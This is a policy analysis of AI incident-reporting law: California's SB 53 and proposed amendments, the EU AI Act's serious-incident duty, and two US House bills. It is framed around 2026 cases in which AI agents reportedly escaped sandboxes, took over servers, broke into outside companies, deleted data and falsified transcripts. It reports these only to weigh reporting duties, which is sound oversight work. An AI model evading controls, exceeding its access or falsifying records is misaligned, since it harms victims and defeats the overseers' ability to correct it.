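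It was also a change of mind for Newsom. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that in 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that included outside audits and a kill switch. The bill also set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Wiener also wrote SB 53, the compromise that followed. He told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong, but by September, Pho reported, he was saying that Newsom should have gone with SB 1047.

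### What the state and LawAI would change

California's recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November and go well beyond reporting. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a power to order a model halted when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also describes a power to cap the use of AI to design more capable AI.

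The recommendations would require developers to report more incidents and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. LawAI has published its own proposed amendments to SB 53, which keep the 15-day deadline and focus on which events a developer must report.

| | SB 53 today | LawAI's amendments | State recommendations |
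|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mostly death, injury or mass harm | Listed events, with or without harm, and near misses | More kinds of safety incident |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Unchanged | 48 hours |
| Investigation | No specific power | Cal OES can compel records and testimony | Cal OES investigates after each emergency shutdown |
| Access to findings | Governor, legislature, federal government and state agencies | Also other states and developers with the same weakness | Auditors give the state unredacted findings |

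LawAI's first priority is what triggers a report. Whether or not anyone was harmed, a developer would have to report when a model gets around its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, when someone tampers with or steals the weights of an unreleased model, and when critical infrastructure is damaged or disrupted. An engineer can recognise these events from the logs without first assessing catastrophic risk.

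The difference is large for the 2026 cases. The Hugging Face break-in would have been reportable both as an escape from controls and as a cyberattack. The attacks by Anthropic's models would also have been reportable, even though the models did not have to escape from anything. The same is true of the breach of the Australian health portal, which OpenAI found on 11 August. Under SB 53's existing 15-day deadline, California would have learned of that breach by 26 August, about two weeks before Australia did. This exposes a gap in the proposal, which does not require a developer to tell the victim.

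LawAI would add a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company can't avoid reporting them by not looking for them. For an intrusion like Anthropic's earliest, which went unnoticed for months, this duty matters more than the state's shorter deadline.

The amendments would also require frontier developers to report incidents regardless of the model's size. At present, they need not report an incident with a model trained below the computing threshold. LawAI notes that public information doesn't show whether OpenAI's research model is above that threshold. It also expects more efficient training to soon produce models below the threshold that are more capable than today's best. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions of frontier models and developers, starting by 1 January 2027, but not of its definition of a critical safety incident. LawAI's proposal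 would let Cal OES add new kinds of incident by regulation, without waiting for the legislature.

Developers would have to report near misses, along with anything else they believe is important to public safety, public health or national security. KQED mentions a July case that might qualify, in which a different unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI paused the model. The catch-all gives an honest developer a clear reason to report, but it would be very hard to enforce against a dishonest one because it depends on the developer's own opinion.

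Finally, Cal OES could compel records and testimony, tell a developer which questions to investigate, examine the systems with outside experts and publish its findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. California already has some general powers of this kind, but LawAI considers them inadequate for AI incidents. Bonta's lawsuit offers some support for that view. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the lawsuit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

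### Objections to widening the law

The most practical objection is that Cal OES could receive more reports than it can handle. Agents frequently get around controls, often in trivial ways, and OpenAI and others were examining tens of thousands of odd episodes by September. LawAI's wording sets no minimum severity for incidents in which a model circumvents its developer's controls, so many of those episodes might qualify. As a partial answer, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise less urgent reports and file them periodically. That would work for an agent that dodges a paywall, but the state would want a separate and prompt report of a break-in at another company.

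Arnold and Llerena think many events, including the Hugging Face break-in, could have a relaxed reporting timetable so that engineers can concentrate on containing the problem. They would accept a bare notice first and the details later. The state's 48-hour deadline would be reasonable if it applied only to that first notice. OpenAI published its statement the day after it learned that its models were probably responsible, so it could have sent Cal OES a short notice just as quickly.

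Others like SB 53 because it is narrow. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises its clear scope and reliance on existing safety standards, and argues that its reporting rules are meant to produce the information lawmakers need before they regulate further. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, similarly sees the act as a way to generate evidence. This evidence is meant to ease a dilemma for lawmakers, because AI changes so fast that acting early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed.

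This is a good argument against rushing into shutdown powers or caps on research, but a poor one against wider reporting. A law meant to collect evidence did not require a report on the most instructive incident of its first year, and lawmakers had to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish. Singer and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Even the Reason Foundation shares one of LawAI's worries, that a fixed computing threshold will become a worse measure of the capabilities it was meant to capture.

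A state emergency agency may also be the wrong body to investigate frontier models. Arnold and Llerena, who favour investigative powers in general, warn that states often lack the expertise, resources and political legitimacy to deal with national security, and they expect the federal government to lead on the most serious cases. But California has authority over OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based there, and LawAI's proposal would let Cal OES hire outside experts and share what it learns with the federal government.

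SB 53 also doesn't protect companies that report. It has no equivalent of the federal rule that stops regulators from basing an enforcement action on a company's own report. The official who would enforce a wider reporting duty is now suing OpenAI. Lawyers for OpenAI and every other developer would have good reason to read any new definition as narrowly as they could. LawAI's amendments for California don't address the lack of protection, although LawAI suggests a safe harbour for companies that report under the EU's AI Act.

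### Whether large companies gain

OpenAI's request raised a different suspicion, that stricter rules could protect its lead. Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said that a company of OpenAI's size may be able to absorb the cost of new safety rules when its competitors can't. The request could also help OpenAI look responsible to regulators and investors a month after its models had hacked another company.

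OpenAI said that its new safeguards for training and testing had taken substantial engineering work, delayed its research and used a meaningful amount of computing power. It has already done much of this work, so a law requiring rivals to adopt similar safeguards would burden OpenAI relatively little.

How strongly this counts against changing the law depends on the change. Compulsory monitoring of every training run could be a heavy burden for a smaller frontier developer, and so could the November proposal for baseline standards that all AI developers must meet. A duty to report incidents is much cheaper, and the companies it applies to can afford it, since they can all afford to train a model above the threshold. LawAI's detection duty falls somewhere in between, because searching millions of transcripts is expensive. Its cost would depend on what Cal OES accepted as "reasonable". OpenAI's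 motives may well be mixed, but Wiener and LawAI also want a stronger law, and neither has a lead in the AI industry to protect.

### Where the amendments stand

California had not changed the definition by 5 December 2026. The November recommendations aren't binding and need legislation. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, according to CalMatters. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January. Federal preemption could still make the effort moot.

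A bill that combined reporting with shutdown powers and caps on AI research would probably face more opposition than one on reporting alone. OpenAI would find it awkward to oppose a reporting-only bill after its August request. In the meantime, if a developer's model broke into another company, the developer could reach the same conclusion about SB 53 that the state reached in the Hugging Face case. New York's law will take effect on 1 January with the same definition that California is trying to replace.

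## The European Union's serious-incident duty

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to a regulator, though not an American one. According to LawAI, it told the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents". This duty came closer than any other in force in July 2026 to covering what OpenAI's agents did to another company. But the Act's definition of a serious incident fits a digital break-in badly, and OpenAI did not report the RubyGems attack to the AI Office.

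### A definition written for AI systems

The duty, in Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2025. It covers providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", roughly what American laws call frontier models. The act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

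Article 3(49), reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, treats an incident or malfunction involving an AI system as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
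- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition mentions AI systems but not models. In the act, a model is a component, and a system is a particular setup that uses the model, such as a chatbot. LawAI explains that lawmakers first wrote the act for systems with a specific purpose. They added the rules on models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and those rules rely on the older definition without adapting it.

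LawAI thinks harm to property is the only listed outcome that the Hugging Face break-in could plausibly fit. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing on the public record suggests a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. But "property", at least in the rules for AI systems, seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

The Commission's draft guidance on incidents doesn't settle the matter. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that its tests include how significant the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is. Those tests fit physical damage better than the copying of credentials, which leaves the originals intact. Moreover, the draft concerns a separate duty, in Article 73, for AI systems that the act classes as high-risk. The European Commission (2025) expressly excluded the duty for general-purpose models from the draft.

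Anthropic's worst case fits the definition a little better. Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records from a company's database. If the company couldn't restore them, a court that accepted data as property might call the loss serious harm. The model also downloaded user data in bulk. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so the third outcome might apply if the users were in Europe, but only if someone had breached an obligation under EU law.

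### The Commission's wider reading

The European Commission tried to close this gap before any of the 2026 incidents. Paragraph 103 of its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) states that the duty also covers "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". Its examples are cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights out of secure storage, including by the model itself. The Commission includes such breaches because they may affect two other duties in Article 55: to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to keep the model and its infrastructure secure.

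The Code of Practice contains the same category and sets a reporting deadline for it. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission to give developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the act. Zacherl (2025), a vice-chair of one of the drafting groups, reproduces the full text in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial website. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Under Measure 9.3, the deadline for a first report depends on what the model's involvement led to.

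| Result | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including copying of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts on the day the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. A hack must be reported sooner than a death, probably because an intruder can still be active or move on to other targets, and a model's part in a death may take longer to establish.

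OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files on 20 July, so a report on the break-in would have been due by 25 July. LawAI does not say when OpenAI filed one. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by 24 July, so its reports would have been due by 29 July, the day before it told the public.

### How much weight each document carries

| Document | What it contributes | Legal weight |
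|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 3 and 55 | The duty and the definition | Binding |
| AI Act, recitals | Lawmakers' explanation of the articles | Help courts interpret the act, but create no duties |
| Commission guidelines | Cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents | Not binding on developers, but the basis for the Commission's enforcement |
| Code of Practice | Deadlines and contents of reports | Voluntary |
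| Reporting template | A form for the reports | Creates no duties |

Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. Until it does, the Commission's view matters a great deal because the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. A developer that signs the Code can expect the Commission to focus on whether it keeps its commitments, and keeping them may reduce a fine. A developer that doesn't sign still has the duty in Article 55, but must show its compliance another way and may face more requests for information.

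LawAI finds the wider reading compelling. The Court of Justice interprets EU law by its purpose and context as well as its wording. The reporting duty exists so that the AI Office learns about risks that only developers can see, and a rule that covered a damaged warehouse but not an AI model's attack on a software company would defeat that purpose.

This would probably persuade a court that the Commission may ask for such reports. A court is less certain to uphold a fine against a company for not filing one. The company could point out that the act defines "serious incident" in four clauses, none of which mentions cybersecurity, and that the Commission added that category in a document it concedes is not binding.

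### What the AI Office would learn

The Commission published a reporting template for these incidents in November 2025, which MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* describes as an attempt to make reports consistent. The contents, as act legal summarises them, are much fuller than the short statement California asks for. The first report must give the following, as far as the developer knows:

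- the dates of the incident;
- the harm and the victims;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved, and what evidence there is of its role;
- the developer's response, and what it recommends that the authorities do.

The developer must later provide a root-cause analysis covering the inputs the model received, the outputs that led to the incident, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. In the July case, this would have included the hacking task and probably the safeguards that OpenAI had turned off. The proposed contents of an American CIRCIA report include neither. The developer must also describe related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses, although the Code does not require a report for a near miss alone.

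Developers must update their report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then file a final report within 60 days. If OpenAI had filed on 25 July, its first update would have been due by 22 August, four days before it published its technical report. Act legal notes a small flaw in the template, which has no clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

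The Code also asks developers to look for incidents, though mostly in sources poorly suited to finding cases like these. Under Measure 9.1, they review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and make it easy for outsiders to report problems. They also consider methods from the Code's measure on monitoring models after release. A developer that followed these steps closely might have noticed news coverage of the RubyGems attack in May, but would not necessarily have read the old test transcripts in which Anthropic found its intrusions.

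The reporting commitment also does not require a developer to tell the victim. It covers reports to the AI Office and national authorities, so OpenAI could have met the five-day deadline without contacting Hugging Face.

### Whether the model can be the attacker

A developer could read paragraph 103 as covering only attacks on itself, since "breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" might mean the theft of its weights or a break-in at its data centre. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' takeover of its own research cluster on 19 July but not their attack on Hugging Face. The proposed American rule would produce much the same odd result.

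LawAI argues that the phrase "(self-)exfiltration" rules this out, because a model that copies its own weights is the one carrying out the breach. But such a model still breaches its developer's security, so the phrase shows that a model can be the intruder but not that the victim can be anyone other than the developer.

The Code provides better evidence that the duty covers breaches of outsiders' systems. Its deadline applies when the involvement of a developer's model "led to" a serious cybersecurity breach, which is a natural way to describe what happened at Hugging Face. It also lists cyber offences by a model among the systemic risks that developers must address, and its definition of insider threats includes hostile operations by AI models. The act's own definition supports the same reading. Deaths, damaged infrastructure and harm to property mostly affect outsiders, so it would be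 odd if the one category the Commission added protected only the developer.

Neither the guidelines nor the Code defines "serious". LawAI suggests considering how many agents took part in July, the controls they got around and the transcripts some of them falsified. These facts show how worrying the models' behaviour was, not how much Hugging Face lost. That focus makes sense for a law about systemic risk, but it leaves developers unsure whether smaller incidents count as serious. For example, Google's model broke into three companies and stopped each time it realised the company was real. A lawyer could defend either answer to whether Google had to report this.

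### Internal-only models

The act is harder to apply to the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. It covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and OpenAI says it never intended to release this one.

OpenAI could also rely on three exclusions in the text that Eduverse reproduces. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of models before they reach the market. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before placing them on the market.

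The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the act. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in a sandbox. Their escape led to attacks on real companies, but it hardly turned a hacking test into that kind of trial.

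The simplest of three arguments for covering the research model anyway comes from the lawmakers' own explanation. The European Commission's *Recital 115* applies the duty to report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. Development usually happens before release, so this wording suggests that at least some incidents before release count. But a recital can't override an exemption in the articles.

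A second argument is that a powerful model could count as placed on the market even if it never leaves the company. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into an AI system of its own and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. But the act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU, so the argument fails if everyone who used OpenAI's research model was in the United States.

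The third argument depends on how the Commission counts models. Its guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run (the initial training that gives a model its general abilities) as a single model. That model's life begins when the run starts and includes versions the provider never sells. If the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol came from the same run, the Commission could treat them as one model that OpenAI had already released. OpenAI has said that the two are comparable in scale, but that doesn't show that they came from the same run. The company could settle this by briefly stating whether they did, and the Commission has the power to ask.

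### Why GPT-5.6 Sol matters

Sol played a small part in the break-in, but that part gives the AI Office its strongest legal basis. The agents returned to the internet on 8 July, OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, and the agents first obtained internal information from Hugging Face on 11 July. If the release included Europe, as it presumably did, Sol was on the EU market when agents running on it broke into one of Hugging Face's machines, and the exemption for testing before release would no longer have applied to it.

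OpenAI could argue that the incident began on 8 July, before Sol was released. LawAI calls this a rather technical question and says some writers think it matters less than it seems. They argue that a developer that plans to sell a model in Europe must follow the act from the start of development, even though it can't be enforced until the launch.

The reduced safeguards also give OpenAI only a weak argument that the act does not apply. The Code treats versions of a model with different safeguards as the same model, and the act requires developers to run adversarial tests. It would be strange if a released model fell outside the act because its developer was running tests that the act requires.

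LawAI argues that once Sol's involvement brings the incident within the act, the report has to cover every model that played a significant part. An incident counts if a model leads to it "directly or indirectly", and a report that left out the model mainly responsible for the intrusion would hardly contain the "relevant information". The argument is persuasive, but it makes the duty depend on which models OpenAI happened to test. If OpenAI had run the July tests only on its research model, the harm to Hugging Face could have been the same, but the legal basis for a report would have been much weaker.

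### What OpenAI reported and what it didn't

OpenAI's reporting record is consistent with this narrow reading of the law. It told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, which involved a released model. It did not report the RubyGems attack, which involved internal agents, and it has not said whether it reported the breach of the Australian health portal. LawAI suspects that legal uncertainty explains at least part of the difference in reporting.

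Another possible explanation is that OpenAI did not know about the RubyGems attack until outside researchers approached it, in which case it could not have reported the attack in May. But it had confirmed the incident by 11 September. If this was a serious breach by a covered model, the Code's five-day deadline would have passed by about 16 September. Another possibility is that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident mainly because it was already widely known.

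OpenAI found the Australian breach on 11 August. If the duty applied, a report to the AI Office would have been due by 16 August, 25 days before OpenAI told Australia.

The German wiki is the clearest case with a European victim, but it is probably the weakest legally, because posting on a site that anyone can edit is hard to describe as a serious cybersecurity breach.

These later cases also differ from Hugging Face in their possible penalties. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Hugging Face report was due before then, when developers had a legal duty to report but faced no immediate prospect of a fine for staying silent. OpenAI learned of the Australian breach and confirmed the RubyGems attack after 2 August. It could therefore be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for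 failing to report either one, if the AI Office could show that the duty applied.

### The Commission's inquiries

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called a meeting of the act's panel of scientific experts on 9 October and raised the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and outside testing organisations. According to Punto Informatico, the AI Office followed the panel's advice and sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

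KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and that the Commission had their replies by 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. Members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI a similar question about the number of incidents and received no full answer. The Commission is in a stronger position because the act lets it fine a company that ignores a formal request or gives misleading information.

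Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, but that the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. A Punto Informatico headline had announced an investigation in October, when the Commission had only asked questions.

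The companies' best defence is likely to be the research exemption. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This policy is sensible because it leaves ordinary research alone and covers only the tests that harm other people. But it is less clearly supported by the act, which applies when a company has placed a model on the market, not when the model has had an effect there. Punto Informatico suggests that the Commission's broad interpretation could set off its first legal clashes with the developers.

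Bloomberg's sources described another approach, which treats the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's guidelines require developers to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, from the start of pre-training. Once a company has released a model, the Commission could therefore examine whether the earlier tests were safe, without proving that any particular break-in was a "serious incident". That case may well be easier to win, but it would leave the scope of the reporting duty uncertain. Even after a finding against OpenAI, the next developer might not know whether it has to file a report.

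The Commission has investigative powers that the reviewers from METR lacked. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require a developer to fix a model or withdraw it from the market. It is less clear whether the Commission has enough staff to use these powers. When the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter finished in July 2025, they backed a call to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and warned that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. The Commission must also protect trade secrets and other confidential information it obtains, so a full public account is unlikely.

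The investigations could also add to political tension with the United States, Bloomberg notes. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

### Sharing reports with other governments

The United States could still benefit. Under Article 78(5) of the act, the Commission and EU member states may exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have agreements guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. LawAI points out that American authorities could thus learn about incidents that US law does not require companies to report. For example, they might receive, through the EU, an American company's report on its attack on another American company.

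The power is optional, and it works only if there is a suitable regulator to receive the reports. The United States has no federal agency with general authority over frontier models, and it is unclear whether a state body such as California's emergency office would qualify. The AI Office also can't share a report it never received. LawAI therefore wants the Commission first to revise its guidelines to confirm that attacks by a model and some near misses count as serious incidents. LawAI would also extend the duty to internal-only models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU. The Commission could revise the guidelines without new legislation, but LawAI is less sure about the extension because it is unclear whether the act, as written, allows it.

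## Federal reporting bills and the White House framework

Under two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives, an office in the Commerce Department would receive AI incident reports. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, the day before OpenAI's agents took control of its package server. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public statement. Either bill would probably have required a report on the Hugging Face break-in. The White House has relied on voluntary arrangements instead.

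### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would leave the Department of Commerce to decide which developers must report. Within 180 days of enactment, the department would set thresholds, based on capability or other measures, for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The department could therefore cover a dangerous model even if it was trained with little computing power.

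The provision most relevant to intrusions would require developers to report behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, get around safeguards or "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges". An attempt would be reportable even if it failed and harmed nobody. Developers would also have to report thefts of model weights and some dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to speed up attacks on widely used software, whether or not the model had attacked anyone. Commerce could add other events by regulation.

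Nathaniel Moran wanted to give the government a formal way to learn when something goes wrong, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. Brendan Steinhauser endorsed the bill and, a month later, helped lead the letter to Trump.

The bill's breadth could be a problem, as with LawAI's proposal for California. The category on evading control has no minimum severity, and every qualifying episode would need a detailed description within seven days. The bill directs Commerce to avoid undue burdens, but the department could not remove a category written into the statute.

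The bill would protect developers that report. The reports would be exempt from public records laws, and nobody could use them as evidence against the developer in court. No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. But officials could still act on a report to prevent harm, and anyone could sue using evidence from other sources. California, for example, could have relied on OpenAI's published technical report.

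The ban on using reports to regulate may be too broad. If Commerce learned from a report that a developer's sandboxes were leaking, the developer could argue that the department could not use the report to impose a containment rule on it. The exception for preventing harm might cover this case, but clearer wording would be better.

Commerce could issue subpoenas, take sworn testimony and fine a developer up to $2 million a day. These powers are for checking compliance with the reporting duty, not for finding out why a model misbehaved. But an official checking whether a report was complete would need many of the same logs as one investigating the misbehavior.

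### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's computing threshold and the same four kinds of critical safety incident. It would greatly improve on California's rules by making unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control reportable even if nobody died or was hurt. Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days.

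Every developer above the computing threshold would have to report incidents, whatever its revenue. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need a government-licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously. OpenAI would almost certainly be in this group.

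The report could contain as little detail as California's, although the Under Secretary could require more by regulation. The incident provisions include no subpoena power.

However, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment for the largest developers after a critical safety incident. Unlike METR's reviewers, the verifier conducting the assessment would have a legal right of access to the staff, systems and unredacted records it reasonably needed. The developer would still choose its verifier, but only from organisations that had shown the Commerce Department they were independent of the AI industry.

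The FRONTIER Act would keep incident reports confidential, so the public would learn little from them. Congress and the president would receive an anonymised summary each year, starting by 1 January 2028. But when the bill was introduced, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, said that week's escape from a test environment was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

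Unlike Moran's bill, this one doesn't stop officials from using a report against the company that filed it. It also exempts verifiers' assessments from freedom of information requests but doesn't expressly exempt incident reports. Companies would therefore have more reason to read the reporting duty narrowly.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model, including one used only internally, in response to an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill uses the same harm threshold for catastrophic risk as California. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have justified an order by itself.

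| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Covered entities | Developers of models that Commerce designates | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Trigger | Attempts to evade control or gain unauthorised access; theft of weights; some dangerous capabilities; some near misses | Loss of control; unauthorised access to weights; deception showing greater catastrophic risk; catastrophic harm |
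| Deadline | 7 days, or sooner if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are at imminent risk |
| Recipient | Secretary of Commerce | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records laws | Access limited to officials who need it |
| Use against the developer | Mostly barred | Not barred |
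| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day | $1 million a day |
| State reporting laws | Left in place | Displaced |

Moran's bill, H.R. 9477, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). It gained its first Democratic cosponsor, George Whitesides, on 20 August, as PolicyRisk's *HR9477* records. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to the same committee and to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

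### When the reporting period would have started

Neither bill could have applied in July even if Congress had passed it immediately, because each gives Commerce 180 days to set up the system. The dates below assume that the system was already running and that the research model met the relevant threshold.

The FRONTIER Act does not define loss of control, but any ordinary meaning of the phrase would probably cover the July events.

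Moran's wording fits the break-in even better, because it mentions unauthorised access to systems. But the bill exempts behaviour that results solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, provided that the model is not in production deployment and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in deployment.

OpenAI probably could not excuse the breaches by saying that it was running a test designed to elicit hacking. The test called for attacks on its own targets, not on OpenAI's servers or Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market when agents running on it broke into one of Hugging Face's machines. Agents had also used strangers' credentials during unrelated work in May, which suggests that the test was not the only cause of the behaviour.

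The harder question is when OpenAI knew enough to have to report.

| What OpenAI had learned | Date | Due under Moran's bill | Due under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents were using the package server to reach other machines | 27 June | 4 July | 30 June |
| Someone or something had gained administrator control of the server | 5 July | 12 July | 8 July |
| Agents were active in OpenAI's research systems | 19 July | 26 July | 22 July |
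| Its models had probably broken into Hugging Face | 20 July | 27 July | 23 July |

The reporting period for the break-in at Hugging Face would have started on 20 July. For the loss of control that led to the break-in, the best candidate for a start date is 5 July. The case for 27 June is weaker because the on-call staff probably took the alert for ordinary test activity.

The two bills might treat the earlier dates differently. Under Moran's bill, the seven days begin when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened. OpenAI could say that its leaders had no such belief until 19 July. Under the FRONTIER Act, the period starts when the developer learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief. That wording makes it harder to argue that nobody senior had understood what the facts meant, but it doesn't settle whether an on-call engineer's knowledge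 counts as the company's.

The choice of date would also affect the penalty. If a court had chosen 5 July and OpenAI had first reported on 21 July, the maximum would have been about $13 million under the FRONTIER Act and $18 million under Moran's bill. OpenAI could afford either sum, so the prospect of officials asking who had known what and when would probably be a stronger incentive to report promptly.

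A report by 8 July could not have named Hugging Face as a target, but somebody at OpenAI would have had to explain in writing how a test had taken over a shared server. Writing it might have alerted OpenAI's leaders to the agents' message board, which could have been more useful than anything Commerce did with the report.

The bills would treat Anthropic's cases differently. Its models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems, which fits Moran's wording. But this happened during hacking tests, and Anthropic could argue that the behaviour did not indicate what would happen in deployment, citing what it told Congress about the safeguards on its released models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company might instead deny that it had lost control, because its models did not need to escape from anything.

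If the Australian health portal breach qualified, a report would have been due by 14 August under the FRONTIER Act or 18 August under Moran's bill. Neither bill nor the EU's Code of Practice requires a developer to tell the victim.

### The dispute over preemption

Moran's bill would leave state reporting duties in place. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reporting. The sponsors' July summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the act would displace. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, so California could probably continue its nuisance and unfair-competition suit against OpenAI.

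Earlier attempts to override state AI laws were broader. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Obernolte and Trahan then proposed a three-year preemption in a discussion draft, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June.

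The July bill covers fewer subjects than the June draft, but its preemption has no end date. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, attacked the bill's "three-year" provision at a panel on 1 December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit belongs to the June draft, and Fiefia's objection applies more strongly to the July bill.

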